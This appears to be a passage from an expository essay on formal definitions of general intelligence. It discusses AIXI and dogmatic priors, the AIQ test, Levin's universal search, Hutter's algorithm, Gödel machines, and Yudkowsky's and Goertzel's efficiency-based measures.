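For any computable policy, such as "always press the left button", we can build an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary lottery as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. Leike and Hutter call this permanent lack of reward "hell". We then give this environment a weight of 1/2 and multiply all the ordinary weights by $\varepsilon/2$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number such as 0.01.

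While the agent keeps pressing left, the rigged environment and the ordinary lottery produce the same observations, so experience never shifts the odds between them from 1 to $\varepsilon$. Pressing another button is worth nothing in the rigged environment and at most 1 in the ordinary lottery. Its expected value is therefore at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} < \varepsilon$$

and AIXI will keep pressing left as long as it expects more than $\varepsilon$ from doing so. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, almost any income is enough. Leike and Hutter call these starting weights a *dogmatic prior*, since the fear of hell holds AIXI to an arbitrary ideology. AIXI never tests the threat, so it never discovers that the threat is empty.

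To make an obedient AIXI score badly, they choose a policy that does terribly by the original weights. AIXI follows it for as many turns as they like, and because they discount future rewards, later turns hardly affect the total. For instance, in a task that rewards each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic AIXI can stick to a policy that gets only a third of the bits right, when guessing would get half.

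It is easier still to leave AIXI unchanged and choose the test's weights so that it scores badly. Once we know AIXI's first action, we can put 99.9 per cent of the weight on an environment where that action leads to a reward of 0 for ever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 for ever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while every agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.999.

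Leike and Hutter also rule out one way of comparing agents without weights. One agent would be better than another under any weighting if it did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved in 2002 that no agent is better than AIXI in this sense, but the same is true of every agent. If two agents ever act differently after the same history, some computable environment reproduces that history and, from then on, rewards the first agent for its choice and gives the second no reward. This test therefore can't rank the physicist above a stone, so ranking agents requires weights, as ranking search methods does.

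These proofs concern extreme weights. A school could let a single spelling test decide 99.9 per cent of the final mark, and nobody thinks this possibility makes school marks meaningless. But people reject such a weighting because they have a view about what a school should teach. Legg and Hutter hoped to avoid relying on such views by using computation alone, and nothing in their definition rules out machines rigged to produce extreme weights.

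### Natural machines and gentler worlds

The definition could be restricted to natural reference machines, since the rigged ones do look contrived. Leike and Hutter construct another that has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer, and on it every policy is equally good for an agent with a lifetime of $m$ turns. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior" that stops a computable relative of AIXI from acting at all. But it is much harder to say what a natural machine would be. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to settle this by looking for a stable distribution that gives a machine more weight if other machines can simulate it with short programs. Leike and Hutter report that no such distribution exists.

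A more modest requirement is that an acceptable machine and some standard machine can each simulate the other with a short program. This limits how much the weights can change, but it doesn't exclude every dogma. A dogmatic machine needs only about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ extra bits to run the standard machine's programs, or 7 bits when $\varepsilon = 0.01$. To simulate the dogmatic machine, the standard machine needs a program roughly as long as a description of the standard machine, the policy and $\varepsilon$. The requirement could therefore exclude dogmas about elaborate policies while allowing one about a simple policy such as "always press left". It also depends on somebody's choice of standard machine.

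It also helps to restrict the environments to those in which only the current state affects what happens next and an agent can always return to any state it has left. No mistake is then permanent. In such environments, an agent that chooses actions as AIXI does will eventually behave optimally, as long as it looks further and further ahead. The restriction removes the worst consequence of a bad prior, but it also excludes dangers such as cliffs and poisons, and avoiding those seems to be a large part of what intelligence is for. Agents that eventually become optimal may still differ in how fast they get there, and comparing them across environments still requires weighting the environments.

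Others would change the agent. AIXI gets stuck because it explores too little, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends adding a method such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks one hypothesis at random, according to its probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and Hutter discuss an agent called BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the optimum in every computable environment, whatever the reference machine. But BayesExp has to try actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful. An agent can also meet the same standard by walking into an inescapable trap, since behaving optimally there may be easy. And more exploration would fix AIXI but not the measure, because the test that gives AIXI a low score for its first move would give BayesExp an equally low score if it started with the same move.

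The remaining reply is to accept the dependence. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, suggest that it might be a feature, reflecting that there are many kinds of intelligence. Someone who wanted to measure chess intelligence could choose a machine on which chess-related environments have the shortest programs. This position is consistent, but it means giving up the single scale on which Legg and Hutter wanted to place flies, dogs, people and programs.

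### A version that runs

How much the choice of machine matters in practice is partly an empirical question. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the formula into a test that a computer can run, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They generated programs at random, symbol by symbol, and used each program as an environment. Long programs come up less often than short ones, so the sampling itself supplies the simplicity weights, without any need to calculate an environment's complexity. An agent's AIQ is its average reward over the sample.

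Their reference machine ran BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, plus an added instruction for producing random numbers. They discarded programs that took more than 1,000 computation steps in a turn, since there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever finish. Rewards ranged from −100 to +100, and the first bit of each program determined whether their sign was reversed, so an agent that acts at random gets an AIQ of zero.

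They tested six agents, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. With 100,000 turns per environment, the order from lowest to highest was:

1. Random, which ignores everything.
2. Freq, which tracks the average reward of each action but ignores observations.
3. Q(0), a standard method that learns the value of each action in each situation.
4. Q(λ), which extends Q(0) by passing credit for a reward back to earlier actions.
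5. HLQ(λ), a variant that adjusts its own learning rate.
6. MC-AIXI, a computable approximation to AIXI.

This is the order Legg and Veness expected. It stayed roughly the same when they changed the number of symbols on the machine's tape from 5 to 2, 10 or 20, or swapped the positions of the reward and the observation. They take some comfort in BF being the first and only machine they tried, because they would have been lucky to get sensible results at once if such results were rare among simple machines.

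This is modest support for the natural-machine reply. Legg and Veness acknowledge that variations on one small language are much more alike than different languages would be. The six agents can also be roughly ordered from weakest to strongest, like the agents with the tables, which makes them an easy case. Pairs like A and B, where each agent is good at what the other is bad at, would be a harder test.

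The ranking also depended on the length of the trial. On shorter runs MC-AIXI lost first place, while the other agents kept their order. Legg and Veness think its complex model of the world is slow to learn but ultimately the most powerful. They had replaced the cap on total reward with trials of fixed length, because nobody can check whether a program respects the cap. Fixing the length reintroduced the choice about time that Legg and Hutter wanted to keep out of the formula, and that choice determined which agent counted as the most intelligent.

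For very powerful agents, Legg and Veness also suggest addressing the reference machine problem by letting agents practise on sample environments before the test. They say AIXI would then do well on any machine, because it could learn what sort of problem the machine tends to produce. Practice would presumably help most agents that start with unsuitable expectations, but it wouldn't settle whether A's strengths or B's should count for more, since that depends on the machine used for the final test.

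### Agents that want something else

Suppose that agent A keeps all its abilities but, instead of trying to collect reward, wants only to be surprised by what it observes. The computer scientist Laurent Orseau has studied "knowledge-seeking" agents of this kind. The new A would explore with great skill, and might learn more about each environment than the old A did, but it would collect reward only by accident, so its universal intelligence would probably drop sharply. The measure therefore averages over the goals set by a vast range of tasks, but it isn't neutral about the agent's own goal, because it scores the agent on every task as if it wanted the reward.

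The argument about observable consequences doesn't justify this assumption, because it applies to agents with no objective, whereas a knowledge-seeking agent has one and observably pursues it. Legg and Hutter come close to recognizing the problem when they say that reward is strictly an interpretation of the environment's state, like the pain of touching something hot. They say it would be more accurate to treat whatever assigns the rewards as a third component, a goal system alongside the agent and the environment, but they include it in the environment for convenience. But even a separate goal system would not help the new A if the rewards were based on a standard that A didn't share.

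Alexander and Hutter make the problem precise. They allow rewards between −1 and 1, so that environments can punish as well as reward. Every agent $\pi$ then has a *dual*, $\bar{\pi}$, which acts as $\pi$ would if it saw every reward with its sign flipped. Every environment also has a dual, which flips the sign of the rewards it gives. If an agent earns 0.9 in some environment, its dual earns −0.9 in the dual environment.

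They call a reference machine symmetric if each environment is exactly as complex as its dual. One can turn any reference machine into a symmetric one, given a suitable way of encoding histories, by making every program begin with a keyword, POS or NEG, that fixes which sign means reward. This is the trick that Legg and Veness used with their first bit. On a symmetric machine,

$$\Upsilon(\bar{\pi}) = -\Upsilon(\pi)$$

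for every agent. An agent that ignores rewards behaves the same whether or not someone flips their signs, so it is its own dual. Its score has to equal minus itself, and the only such number is zero.

A score of zero seems right for an agent that blindly repeats one action, because any reward it happens to gain in one environment is offset by an equal loss in the dual. But the proof doesn't assume that the agent is unintelligent. The knowledge-seeking A also scores exactly zero on this version of the measure, however capable it is, provided that it is curious about the observations and not the reward signal. The same would be true of a physicist who worked out the environment's laws from the observations and ignored the rewards.

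A score of zero may be correct if universal intelligence measures performance, but such a measure can't give the orthogonality thesis its meaning, because a change of final goal would by itself lower an agent's intelligence. Alexander and Hutter see this problem for an agent that skilfully seeks punishment. It gets a large negative score, even though answering every question wrong on a true-false test is as hard as answering every question right. They therefore consider using the absolute value, $|\Upsilon|$, which they say would fit the orthogonality thesis better. They decline to choose between the two versions, describing $\Upsilon$ as a measure of performance and $|\Upsilon|$ as a measure of the ability to push rewards consistently to either extreme.

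Taking the absolute value makes the measure neutral between two goals, reward and its exact opposite. The physicist still scores zero, since the absolute value of zero is zero. Even some capable agents that care only about reward score zero. Alexander and Hutter describe an agent that tosses a coin at the start of each interaction to decide whether to act throughout as some agent $\pi$ or as its dual. If $\pi$ is brilliant, the coin-tosser pursues either reward or punishment brilliantly every time, but its average score is zero, and so is the absolute value.

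A more thorough repair would let the goal vary along with the agent. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) takes a step in this direction by generalising AIXI. Its agent keeps AIXI's starting beliefs, with a weight of $2^{-K}$ for each hypothesis, but maximises the expected value of a utility function, which gives a number to each possible history of actions and observations, so the environment need not send rewards. The utility function has to be continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future can change its value only slightly. Otherwise there may be no best policy. For example, if an agent could press a button once, for a payment of $1 - 1/t$ at turn $t$, it would always do better to wait one more turn.

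This comes close to the separation that the orthogonality thesis needs, in which the same beliefs and the same way of choosing actions can be combined with almost any final goal. But some of AIXI's hypotheses are programs that stop producing observations, and no algorithm can remove them all, so a utility function also needs a value for histories that break off. Researchers have often treated the break as the agent's death, with no reward afterwards. Wyeth and Hutter think it equally natural to treat it as ignorance about what comes next, and one way to handle such ignorance is to assume the worst.

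The choice can reverse a ranking. In one of their examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a risky action gives 2 but has an even chance of ending the history before the reward arrives. Rewards halve in value each turn. If the end means death, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. If it means ignorance, the risky policy is worth 4/3 and ranks higher, because even the worst continuation gives the environment's lowest reward, 1, every turn.

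Wyeth and Hutter generalise the agent rather than the measure of intelligence. One might get a goal-neutral measure from their work by scoring each agent on its own utility function instead of the environment's reward. An observer would then need to know that function, and behaviour alone doesn't reveal it. For example, an agent that always presses the left button is flawless under a continuous utility function that assigns a little utility to each press. An observer could avoid this problem by giving every agent the same utility function to maximise and repeating the test with other functions. But that works only for agents that adopt the goals people give them, and the knowledge-seeking A would go on looking for surprises.

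## Universal search: an optimal solver for any problem handed to it

The mathematician Leonid Levin devised an algorithm that has no goal of its own and solves any problem people give it, provided that a solution exists and can be checked. It fits the goal-as-input reading better than the General Problem Solver did, because people don't have to supply new knowledge for each class of problems. In *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973), Levin claimed that such an algorithm takes the shortest possible time, apart from a constant factor and a small addition. The two-page paper gave no proof, which was normal for Russian papers of the period, according to Computational Complexity's *The Levin Translation* (2024).

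### Running every program at once

John McCarthy's 1956 paper *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines* called a problem *well-defined* if a test can confirm any correct solution in a finite number of steps. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 is well-defined, because anyone can test a proposed pair by multiplying. One way to solve such a problem is to test every possible answer in order, which will eventually find 83 and 97. McCarthy compared this to looking for a proof of a conjecture by checking all possible English essays.

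He also considered going through programs instead of answers, since a program can make use of the data in the problem. Levin's algorithm, known as *universal search*, does the same and adds a rule for dividing the time:

1. List every program in some programming language in which no program is the beginning of another.
2. Run them all side by side, giving a program of $\ell$ bits a share $2^{-\ell}$ of the computing time.
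3. Whenever a program produces an answer, test it, and count the time for the test against that program's share.
4. Stop at the first answer that passes.

A 3-bit program gets an eighth of the time and a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024. The shares add up to no more than 1 because no program is the beginning of another, the same rule that limited the total of the weights in universal intelligence. No computer can start infinitely many programs at once, but *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a version that works in phases. Phase 10 runs every program shorter than 10 bits, allowing 64 steps for a 4-bit program and 2 steps for a 9-bit one. Each new phase doubles these allowances and adds longer programs.

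The guarantee follows from the shares. Suppose that a program $p$ solves problem $x$, and that running it and testing its answer takes $t_p(x)$ steps. After $T$ steps in total, $p$ has had $T \cdot 2^{-\ell(p)}$ of them, so it has finished once $T$ reaches $2^{\ell(p)}\, t_p(x)$. If another program finds a correct answer sooner, the search stops sooner. Therefore

$$T \le 2^{\ell(p)} \cdot t_p(x)$$

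apart from the cost of switching between programs. This holds for every program that solves the problem, including the one that makes the right-hand side smallest, and nobody needs to know which one that is. A program that is one bit longer has to be twice as fast to give an equally good bound.

Suppose that the best program is 100 bits long, about as much information as twelve typed characters, and that running it and testing its answer takes a microsecond. The bound on the search time is then about $2^{100}$ microseconds, or $4 \times 10^{16}$ years, roughly three million times the age of the universe. For a 50-bit program it would be about 36 years, and for a 20-bit program about one second. The search might end sooner if a shorter but slower program also solves the problem. A 40-bit program that takes an hour, for instance, would end the search within about 125 million years.

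### What the constant hides

The factor $2^{\ell(p)}$ depends on the program $p$ but not on the problem $x$. If $p$ factors whole numbers, $2^{\ell(p)}$ is the same for a number with ten digits as for one with ten thousand. This makes universal search *asymptotically optimal*, which means that it takes at most a constant times as long as any rival program. The constant depends on the rival and can be arbitrarily large.

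Universal search can guarantee a large improvement over testing every answer, but it may still take too long to be useful. Testing every $n$-bit answer can take $2^n$ steps. If some 100-bit program finds the answer in $n^3$ steps, universal search takes at most $2^{100} n^3$ steps. This bound is smaller than $2^n$ once $n$ reaches 121, and for a 1,000-bit answer it is smaller by a factor of about $2^{870}$. But at $n = 121$ both numbers are already above $10^{36}$, and at a million steps per second neither method would finish in a useful amount of time.

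A solver like this doesn't violate any no-free-lunch theorem, although Achille and Soatto (2026) remark in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* that it sounds as if it should. One reason is that the programs can read the problem, which black-box search forbids. When there is nothing useful to read, the constant factor cancels this advantage. Suppose the problem is to find a random $n$-bit password, and the test returns only "right" or "wrong". The only fast programs are those that contain the password. They are about $n$ bits long, so the factor is about $2^n$, the number of tries needed to test every password.

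The length of a program also depends on the language, so each language has its own version of universal search. In universal intelligence, a choice of this kind could reverse the ranking of two agents. Here every version is asymptotically optimal, because each can find any other among the programs it runs, and so is slower by at most a constant factor. A version that idles for a trillion steps after every useful one is asymptotically optimal too. Asymptotic optimality doesn't require weighting the problems, but only because it doesn't rank solvers whose speeds differ by a constant factor, however large.

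### Hutter's factor of 5

Universal search spends nearly all its time on programs that don't work. Hutter's algorithm replaces the factor $2^{\ell(p)}$ with 5, and it also handles problems whose answers take a long time to check. His example is multiplying two large matrices (tables of numbers), where universal search would have to check a vast number of proposed products.

The user supplies a formal specification of the problem, such as a slow program that gives the right answers. Hutter's algorithm then does three things at once:

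- **Proofs (10 per cent of the time).** It goes through all proofs in a system of formal logic, short ones first. Whenever a proof shows that some program always agrees with the specification and never exceeds some time bound, the program and its bound go on a list.
- **Time bounds (10 per cent).** It works out what each bound on the list comes to for the problem at hand, to find the program with the lowest.
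- **Running (80 per cent).** It runs the program with the lowest bound so far for 1 step, then starts again and runs it for 2 steps, then 4, then 8. At each restart it switches to a better program if there is one.

The answer needs no test, because only programs with a proof of correctness get on the list.

The 5 comes from the restarts. Suppose that the best program needs at most $t$ steps. It will finish in the first run that is at least $t$ steps long, and that run is less than $2t$ steps long because the lengths double. All the runs so far add up to less than $4t$ steps. With 80 per cent of the computer's time, $4t$ steps take $5t$. The complete bound is

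$$T \le 5\, t_p(x) + d_p \cdot s_p(x) + c_p$$

where $t_p(x)$ is now the proven time bound for program $p$, $s_p(x)$ is the time needed to calculate that bound, and $d_p$ and $c_p$ are constants that don't depend on $x$.

The overhead has moved into these constants. Hutter puts $c_p$ at $40 \cdot 2^{L+1}$ times a number that grows with $L^2$, where $L$ is the length of the proof in bits, because the algorithm has to go through all the shorter proofs first. For a proof of 1,000 bits, which would fit on two lines of this page, $c_p$ comes to nearly $10^{309}$ steps even if the unspecified number is just $L^2$. The other constant, $d_p$, is $40 \cdot 2^{\ell(p)+\ell(t_p)}$. This is larger than Levin's factor, but it multiplies only the time needed to calculate a bound, and that time is often very short.

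But the algorithm has to spend the time $c_p$ only once if it keeps its list of proofs. On later problems of the same kind, it can then reach one fifth of the best provable speed almost immediately. Hutter calls his bounds for the constants "tremendous" and warns that computer scientists' usual notation for running times can be very misleading, because it ignores constants even as large as $10^{42}$.

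Hutter's algorithm competes only with programs that have a proof of correctness and a proven time bound. This restriction is essential because, as Manuel Blum proved, some problems have no fastest program. For every program that solves them, there is a much faster one. Hutter also shows that a single program can be both nearly the fastest and nearly the shortest of those that provably solve a problem. It can be short because it can discover special tricks as it runs instead of having them built in.

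### Solvers that act

Factoring a number has a single answer, whereas an agent has to keep choosing actions as observations come in. For agents, Hutter had already devised a time-bounded version of AIXI, the uncomputable agent with the highest universal intelligence. It does better than any other agent limited to length $l$ and time $t$ per turn, but its own computing time per turn is of the order of $t \cdot 2^l$. If $l$ is 100 bits and $t$ is a microsecond, each turn could take $4 \times 10^{16}$ years. This is a more serious defect than slowness at factoring, since 8,051 will still have the same factors when the search ends. The theory assumes that the environment waits for the agent's move, as an opponent does in chess without a clock, and that assumption fails for tasks such as driving.

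Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) proposed a solver that could reduce its own constants. A Gödel machine starts with any ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the machine's own code, whatever its builders know about the environment, and a utility function that values future outcomes and penalizes computing time. The machine replaces its code only when it has proved that replacing it now has higher utility than keeping it. The utility of keeping the code includes the chance of finding a better replacement later, so the machine doesn't simply take the first improvement it finds. The replacement can also change the part that searches for proofs, whereas Levin's and Hutter's algorithms never change their own search procedures.

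The builders still choose the utility function, so the goal is an input here too. The machine also has to ignore any improvement that it can't prove to be one. Schmidhuber says this shouldn't worry us, because humans can't do much either if no proof exists. That seems to underrate what people can do without proof. Sailors ate lemons to prevent scurvy long before anyone could have deduced from axioms that it would work. A Gödel machine could use such evidence if its axioms specified how much weight to give to trials, but then somebody would have had to get that weighting right beforehand.

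### Is a solver that finishes too late intelligent?

One argument for counting universal search as generally intelligent is that, unlike any person, it will solve every checkable problem that has a solution, including problems nobody has thought of yet. Its slowness need not count against it. We don't usually say that a proof shows less understanding because its author took ten years, and running a chess program on a slower computer doesn't make its method less clever. On this view, universal search contains the general part of intelligence, and making it faster is an engineering problem.

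Some of the engineering has worked. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff pointed out in the 1980s that experience can shorten the codes of useful programs, for example by giving short names to parts that worked before, and each bit saved halves the bound. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes a system that reserves half its time for programs that extend its latest success. The system first spent about 0.3 days on a personal computer learning to write any number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s. Using this solution, it found a program for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, in a few more days. The program solved every case up to 30 discs, the largest of which takes more than a billion moves.

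Li (2026), in *From Levin's Universal Search to Policy-Guided Tree Search*, reviews a descendant that searches through sequences of moves instead of programs. A *policy*, usually one learned from earlier puzzles, gives each move a probability, and the search needs to examine at most

$$\frac{d}{\pi}$$

positions, where $d$ is the number of moves in a solution and $\pi$ is the probability of the whole sequence. For a 20-move solution, a policy that gives each correct move a probability of 1/2 leads to a bound of 21 million positions. With a probability of 0.9 per move, the bound is about 165. Li reports that one version learned to solve Rubik's Cube within a few hundred positions, although he doubts that the approach will scale to games as large as Go.

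But these successes also support the opposite answer, because everything that made the systems useful was in the constant. Achille and Soatto prove that the greatest speed-up a universal solver can gain from past data is a factor of $2^I$, where $I$ is the number of bits of information the data share with the solution. In the example of the 100-bit program, 40 shared bits could cut the bound from $4 \times 10^{16}$ years to about 37,000 years, and 80 shared bits could cut it to a second. Most people would say the solver had become far more intelligent. But it was asymptotically optimal before it learned anything, so asymptotic optimality doesn't measure this improvement.

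Better engineering probably can't remove the constant either. Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, studied whether it could grow only polynomially with the length of the program (like its square or cube, say) instead of exponentially. If the constant in universal search grew this slowly, the search would find every $n$-bit answer in polynomial time as long as answers were quick to check, because a program that prints an $n$-bit answer is only slightly longer than $n$ bits. That would prove that P = NP, which most experts think is false. Levin's 1973 paper also identified six problems with quickly checkable answers that are at least as hard as all other problems of this type. So there is probably no general way to make universal search fast, though knowing something about a problem can sometimes make the search fast on it.

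The founders of artificial intelligence took the same view of brute force. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which gave the field its name, notes that trying all possible answers will solve any well-defined problem, and calls for a criterion of efficiency to exclude that method. McCarthy later recalled that working backwards from the test alone hadn't seemed promising even at the time, and he turned to methods that use knowledge of facts. One of his complaints was that working from the test alone involves no concept of partial success. Universal search has the same fault, because it gives a program no extra time even if the program can detect that it is close to an answer.

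Achille and Soatto call systems "savants" if they get right answers by exhaustive computation and without insight. They point out that with unlimited time one could prove any provable theorem by trying every possible proof, without studying mathematics. They would measure intelligence by success per unit of time or computation.

The case for no is stronger if the question is what "intelligent" should mean. Anyone who can follow instructions could carry out the four steps of universal search with a pencil, given unlimited paper and time. If competence in principle were enough, the physicist and her least gifted student would be equally intelligent, and so would any ordinary computer with unlimited memory. The definition would separate things that can run any program from things that can't, a distinction that is important in computer science but a poor match for the everyday concept. Method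 and speed are different things, as the case for yes holds, but a slower computer slows every method by the same factor, whereas the constant in universal search measures how little information about where to look is built into the method.

If speed counts, however, weights are needed again. The shares of computing time can't add up to more than 1, so at most about a million programs ($2^{20}$) can have a share as large as $2^{-20}$. Someone's judgment or past experience has to determine which programs those are, and that choice determines which problems the solver solves quickly. A solver for mathematicians and one for chess players could both be asymptotically optimal and each be fast in its own subject, so ranking them would require weights, as it did with the two librarians.

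### Problems without a test

Universal search also depends on someone else to specify what counts as a solution. The simplest problem it can't handle is one with no solution. Asked to factor 8,053, which is prime, it would search forever. McCarthy noted that a machine of this kind "will never know enough to give up". Asking for a proof that there are no factors sometimes avoids this, since a test can recognize a proof.

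Other problems have better and worse answers but no test that identifies the best one. McCarthy's example of a worthwhile problem that isn't well-defined is one where we can't decide, in a reasonable time, whether an answer can be improved. Planning a city's bus routes is probably like this. A planner can set a target, such as an average journey under 25 minutes, and universal search will look for routes that meet it. But it can't determine whether 25 minutes was the right target, or whether another week of searching would be worthwhile. Achille and Soatto have a way of deciding when to stop if the solver can forecast how much its answers will improve, but universal search has no such forecast.

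Universal search also assumes that a solver can abandon an attempt and start again. This works for writing a program and running tests on it, because a failed attempt does no harm. In surgery, a failed attempt can harm the patient, so an algorithm that tries nearly everything would be dangerous even if it had a perfect test for recovery. It would need an accurate simulation of the patient, and building one is a different kind of problem.

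Hutter's algorithm and the Gödel machine cover more than universal search does, but they need a formal specification or a utility function, and Hutter says that his result is no help at all with poorly specified problems. A defender could consistently reply that a vague wish isn't yet a problem, so a problem solver can't be blamed for failing to solve it, but then the user has to turn wishes into problems, which often takes intelligence. In 1911 physicists found that mercury loses its electrical resistance when it is very cold, and they wanted to know why. They couldn't have written a test for a good explanation, because they didn't yet have the concepts it would use. They could have asked for a program that reproduced their measurements, but universal search might well have returned a table of those measurements.

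## Efficient cross-domain optimization: dividing results by resources

Universal search will solve any problem with a checkable answer, but it may take billions of years. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which counts this delay against universal search. *Optimization* here means bringing about outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. *Cross-domain* means doing so in many kinds of situation, and *efficient* means doing so with few resources. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) equates general intelligence with the capacity for efficient cross-domain optimization.

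### Counting outcomes in bits

Suppose that an agent's preferences put every possible outcome in order, from worst to best. Its *optimization power* depends on how few outcomes are at least as good as the outcome $x$ that it achieved:

$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = \log_2 \frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number of outcomes at least as good as } x}$$

The best of 1,048,576 outcomes scores 20 bits, because 1,048,576 is $2^{20}$. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), the second best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits, because a quarter of the outcomes are at least as good. The score depends on how rare a success is, not on how much it matters. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that determines whether the world survives, and setting it correctly scores one bit. Putting a shuffled pack of cards in order scores 226 bits, because a pack has about $2^{226}$ possible orders.

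The average utilities that two agents achieve can't be meaningfully compared, because utilities have no common scale. Adding 3 to all of an agent's utilities, or multiplying them by 5, doesn't change its preferences. Yudkowsky's measure counts outcomes instead, which requires only the order in which the agent ranks them. Each agent can therefore be measured against its own goal, which universal intelligence doesn't allow. The knowledge-seeking agent that scored zero on the symmetric version of universal intelligence would score bits for its surprises on Yudkowsky's measure.

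Counting outcomes works when the list is finite. Otherwise someone has to specify how likely each outcome would be without the agent, and *How to measure optimisation power* questions what a "random try" means. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room within one degree of 20°C. If every temperature from −30°C to 70°C counts equally, that band is a fiftieth of the range, and keeping the room in it is worth 5.6 bits. On a mild day, when the room would be in that band half the time anyway, the same result is worth one bit.

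An agent can also score bits by luck. A lottery winner may get 20, and an agent that picks at random from a long list of outcomes gets about 1.4 on average. Yudkowsky suggests measuring results repeatedly, or rating a plan by how few of all possible plans have an expected utility at least as high. The second method requires numerical utilities again, although their scale still doesn't matter, because only the plan's rank counts.

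The philosopher Toby Ord raised a harder problem in the comments on Yudkowsky's follow-up, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008). Suppose one program has to output 10 million identical binary digits. Only two outputs qualify, so success is worth 9,999,999 bits. Another program has to output 10 million digits that play as a pleasant song in MP3 format. Many more outputs qualify, so success is worth fewer bits, even though composing a song is harder than printing zeros.

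Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy only because people immediately see a short program for it. For a searcher who tried outputs at random and learned only whether each one passed, it would be the harder task. This is true, but it means optimization power measures how hard a task would be for someone with no idea how to do it. Sorting cards, for example, scores 226 bits even though it is unimpressive. Dividing by resources doesn't solve this problem, because printing 10 million zeros takes roughly 10 million operations, or about one bit per operation, whereas the composer scores fewer bits and probably uses far more operations.

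### Bees, beavers and the list of domains

Yudkowsky illustrates "cross-domain" with a bee that builds hives and a beaver that builds dams. Neither can do the other's work, but a person who watches both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure for extra strength. Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI, uses the passage in *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"* (2011) to explain what people have that specialised machines lack. IBM's Watson, for example, beat people at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but could do nothing if someone dropped it in a lake.

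The example works because everyone agrees that hives and dams belong to different domains. But a beaver builds in streams, ponds and drainage ditches, and would be quite general if each of these were a domain. If "building things" were a single domain, the person would have shown less generality than the example suggests. Ord asked which domains Yudkowsky meant, since the no-free-lunch theorems rule out the answer "all domains, weighted equally".

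MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) proposes in a footnote to average optimization power over a standard set of preferences and environments, weighted towards those "relevant to our concerns", with a penalty for using resources. Science would count for more than abstract painting, and the solar system for more than the inside of a black hole. The definition would therefore average over goals, with weights explicitly based on what people care about.

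### The ten-billion-dollar gift and the clever rat

The economist Robin Hanson commented that optimization power doesn't distinguish intelligence from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Muehlhauser's reason for dividing by resources is similar. If Bill Gates gave him ten billion dollars, he would be much more able to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, but nobody would say that his intelligence had gone up. He therefore defines intelligence as

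$$\text{intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{resources used}}$$

MIRI likewise says that when two agents are equally good at getting what they want, the one that needs far fewer resources seems to be optimizing more intelligently.

Legg and Hutter disagree, calling the addition of resource limits to a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if limits on computation are unavoidable, every agent already works under them, and the definition needn't mention them. If the limits are avoidable, someone might discover a vastly more powerful kind of computer, and it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent just because they used so much computation. They add that people don't normally judge intelligence relative to resources. A rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a human would not count as more intelligent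 than a human just because its brain was smaller. Legg and Hutter do consider getting the most intelligence per unit of computation a key goal of AI research, and they point out that universal intelligence rewards agents that learn quickly from data. But they regard a system's efficiency as a separate property from its intelligence.

Dividing by resources is "superfluous" if time passes in the environment while the agent computes. An AI that someone will smash in a year achieves nothing if it is still searching when the year ends, so its slowness already lowers its results. But the environments in universal intelligence pause until the agent moves, so the division would be superfluous only in a version with timed environments.

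The example of a rat that achieves as much as a person is good evidence against dividing by the size of the brain. A rat's brain weighs about 2 grams and a human's about 1,400, so the ratio would make the rat 700 times as intelligent as the person. Most people would say instead that the rat was as intelligent as the person and had a remarkable brain. The example of a gift of money is equally good evidence against counting results alone, because the gift can improve an agent's results without making the agent more intelligent. The two examples are compatible, because the money is outside the agent and the brain is inside it. A definition could divide results by the external resources an agent uses and leave its brain out of the calculation.

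This compromise has two problems. First, computation inside the agent would not count as a resource, so someone who guesses for a billion years would again be as intelligent as someone who sees the answer at once. Second, it is often unclear what counts as inside an AI system. If a company doubles the number of chips on which its AI runs, and this lets the AI solve harder problems, the added chips can be described as more resources for the same agent or as an enlargement of the agent itself. The first description suits a comparison of designs, and the second suits a comparison of working systems. Muehlhauser could agree with Legg and Hutter on every fact about the AI and still disagree with them about whether it had become more intelligent.

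### Goertzel's two definitions

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel built efficiency into a formula like Legg and Hutter's. He published two definitions in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010) and restated them in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021). The first is *pragmatic general intelligence*:

$$\Pi(\pi) = \sum_{\mu,\,g,\,T} \nu(\mu)\;\gamma(g,\mu)\;\tau_{g,\mu}(|T|)\;V^{\pi}_{\mu,g,T}$$

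Here $\nu(\mu)$ is the weight of environment $\mu$, and $\gamma(g,\mu)$ is the weight of goal $g$ in that environment, so lighting a fire can count for more on a beach than under water. $V$ is the reward agent $\pi$ can expect over a period $T$, and $\tau$ is 1 if the length of that period suits the goal and 0 otherwise.

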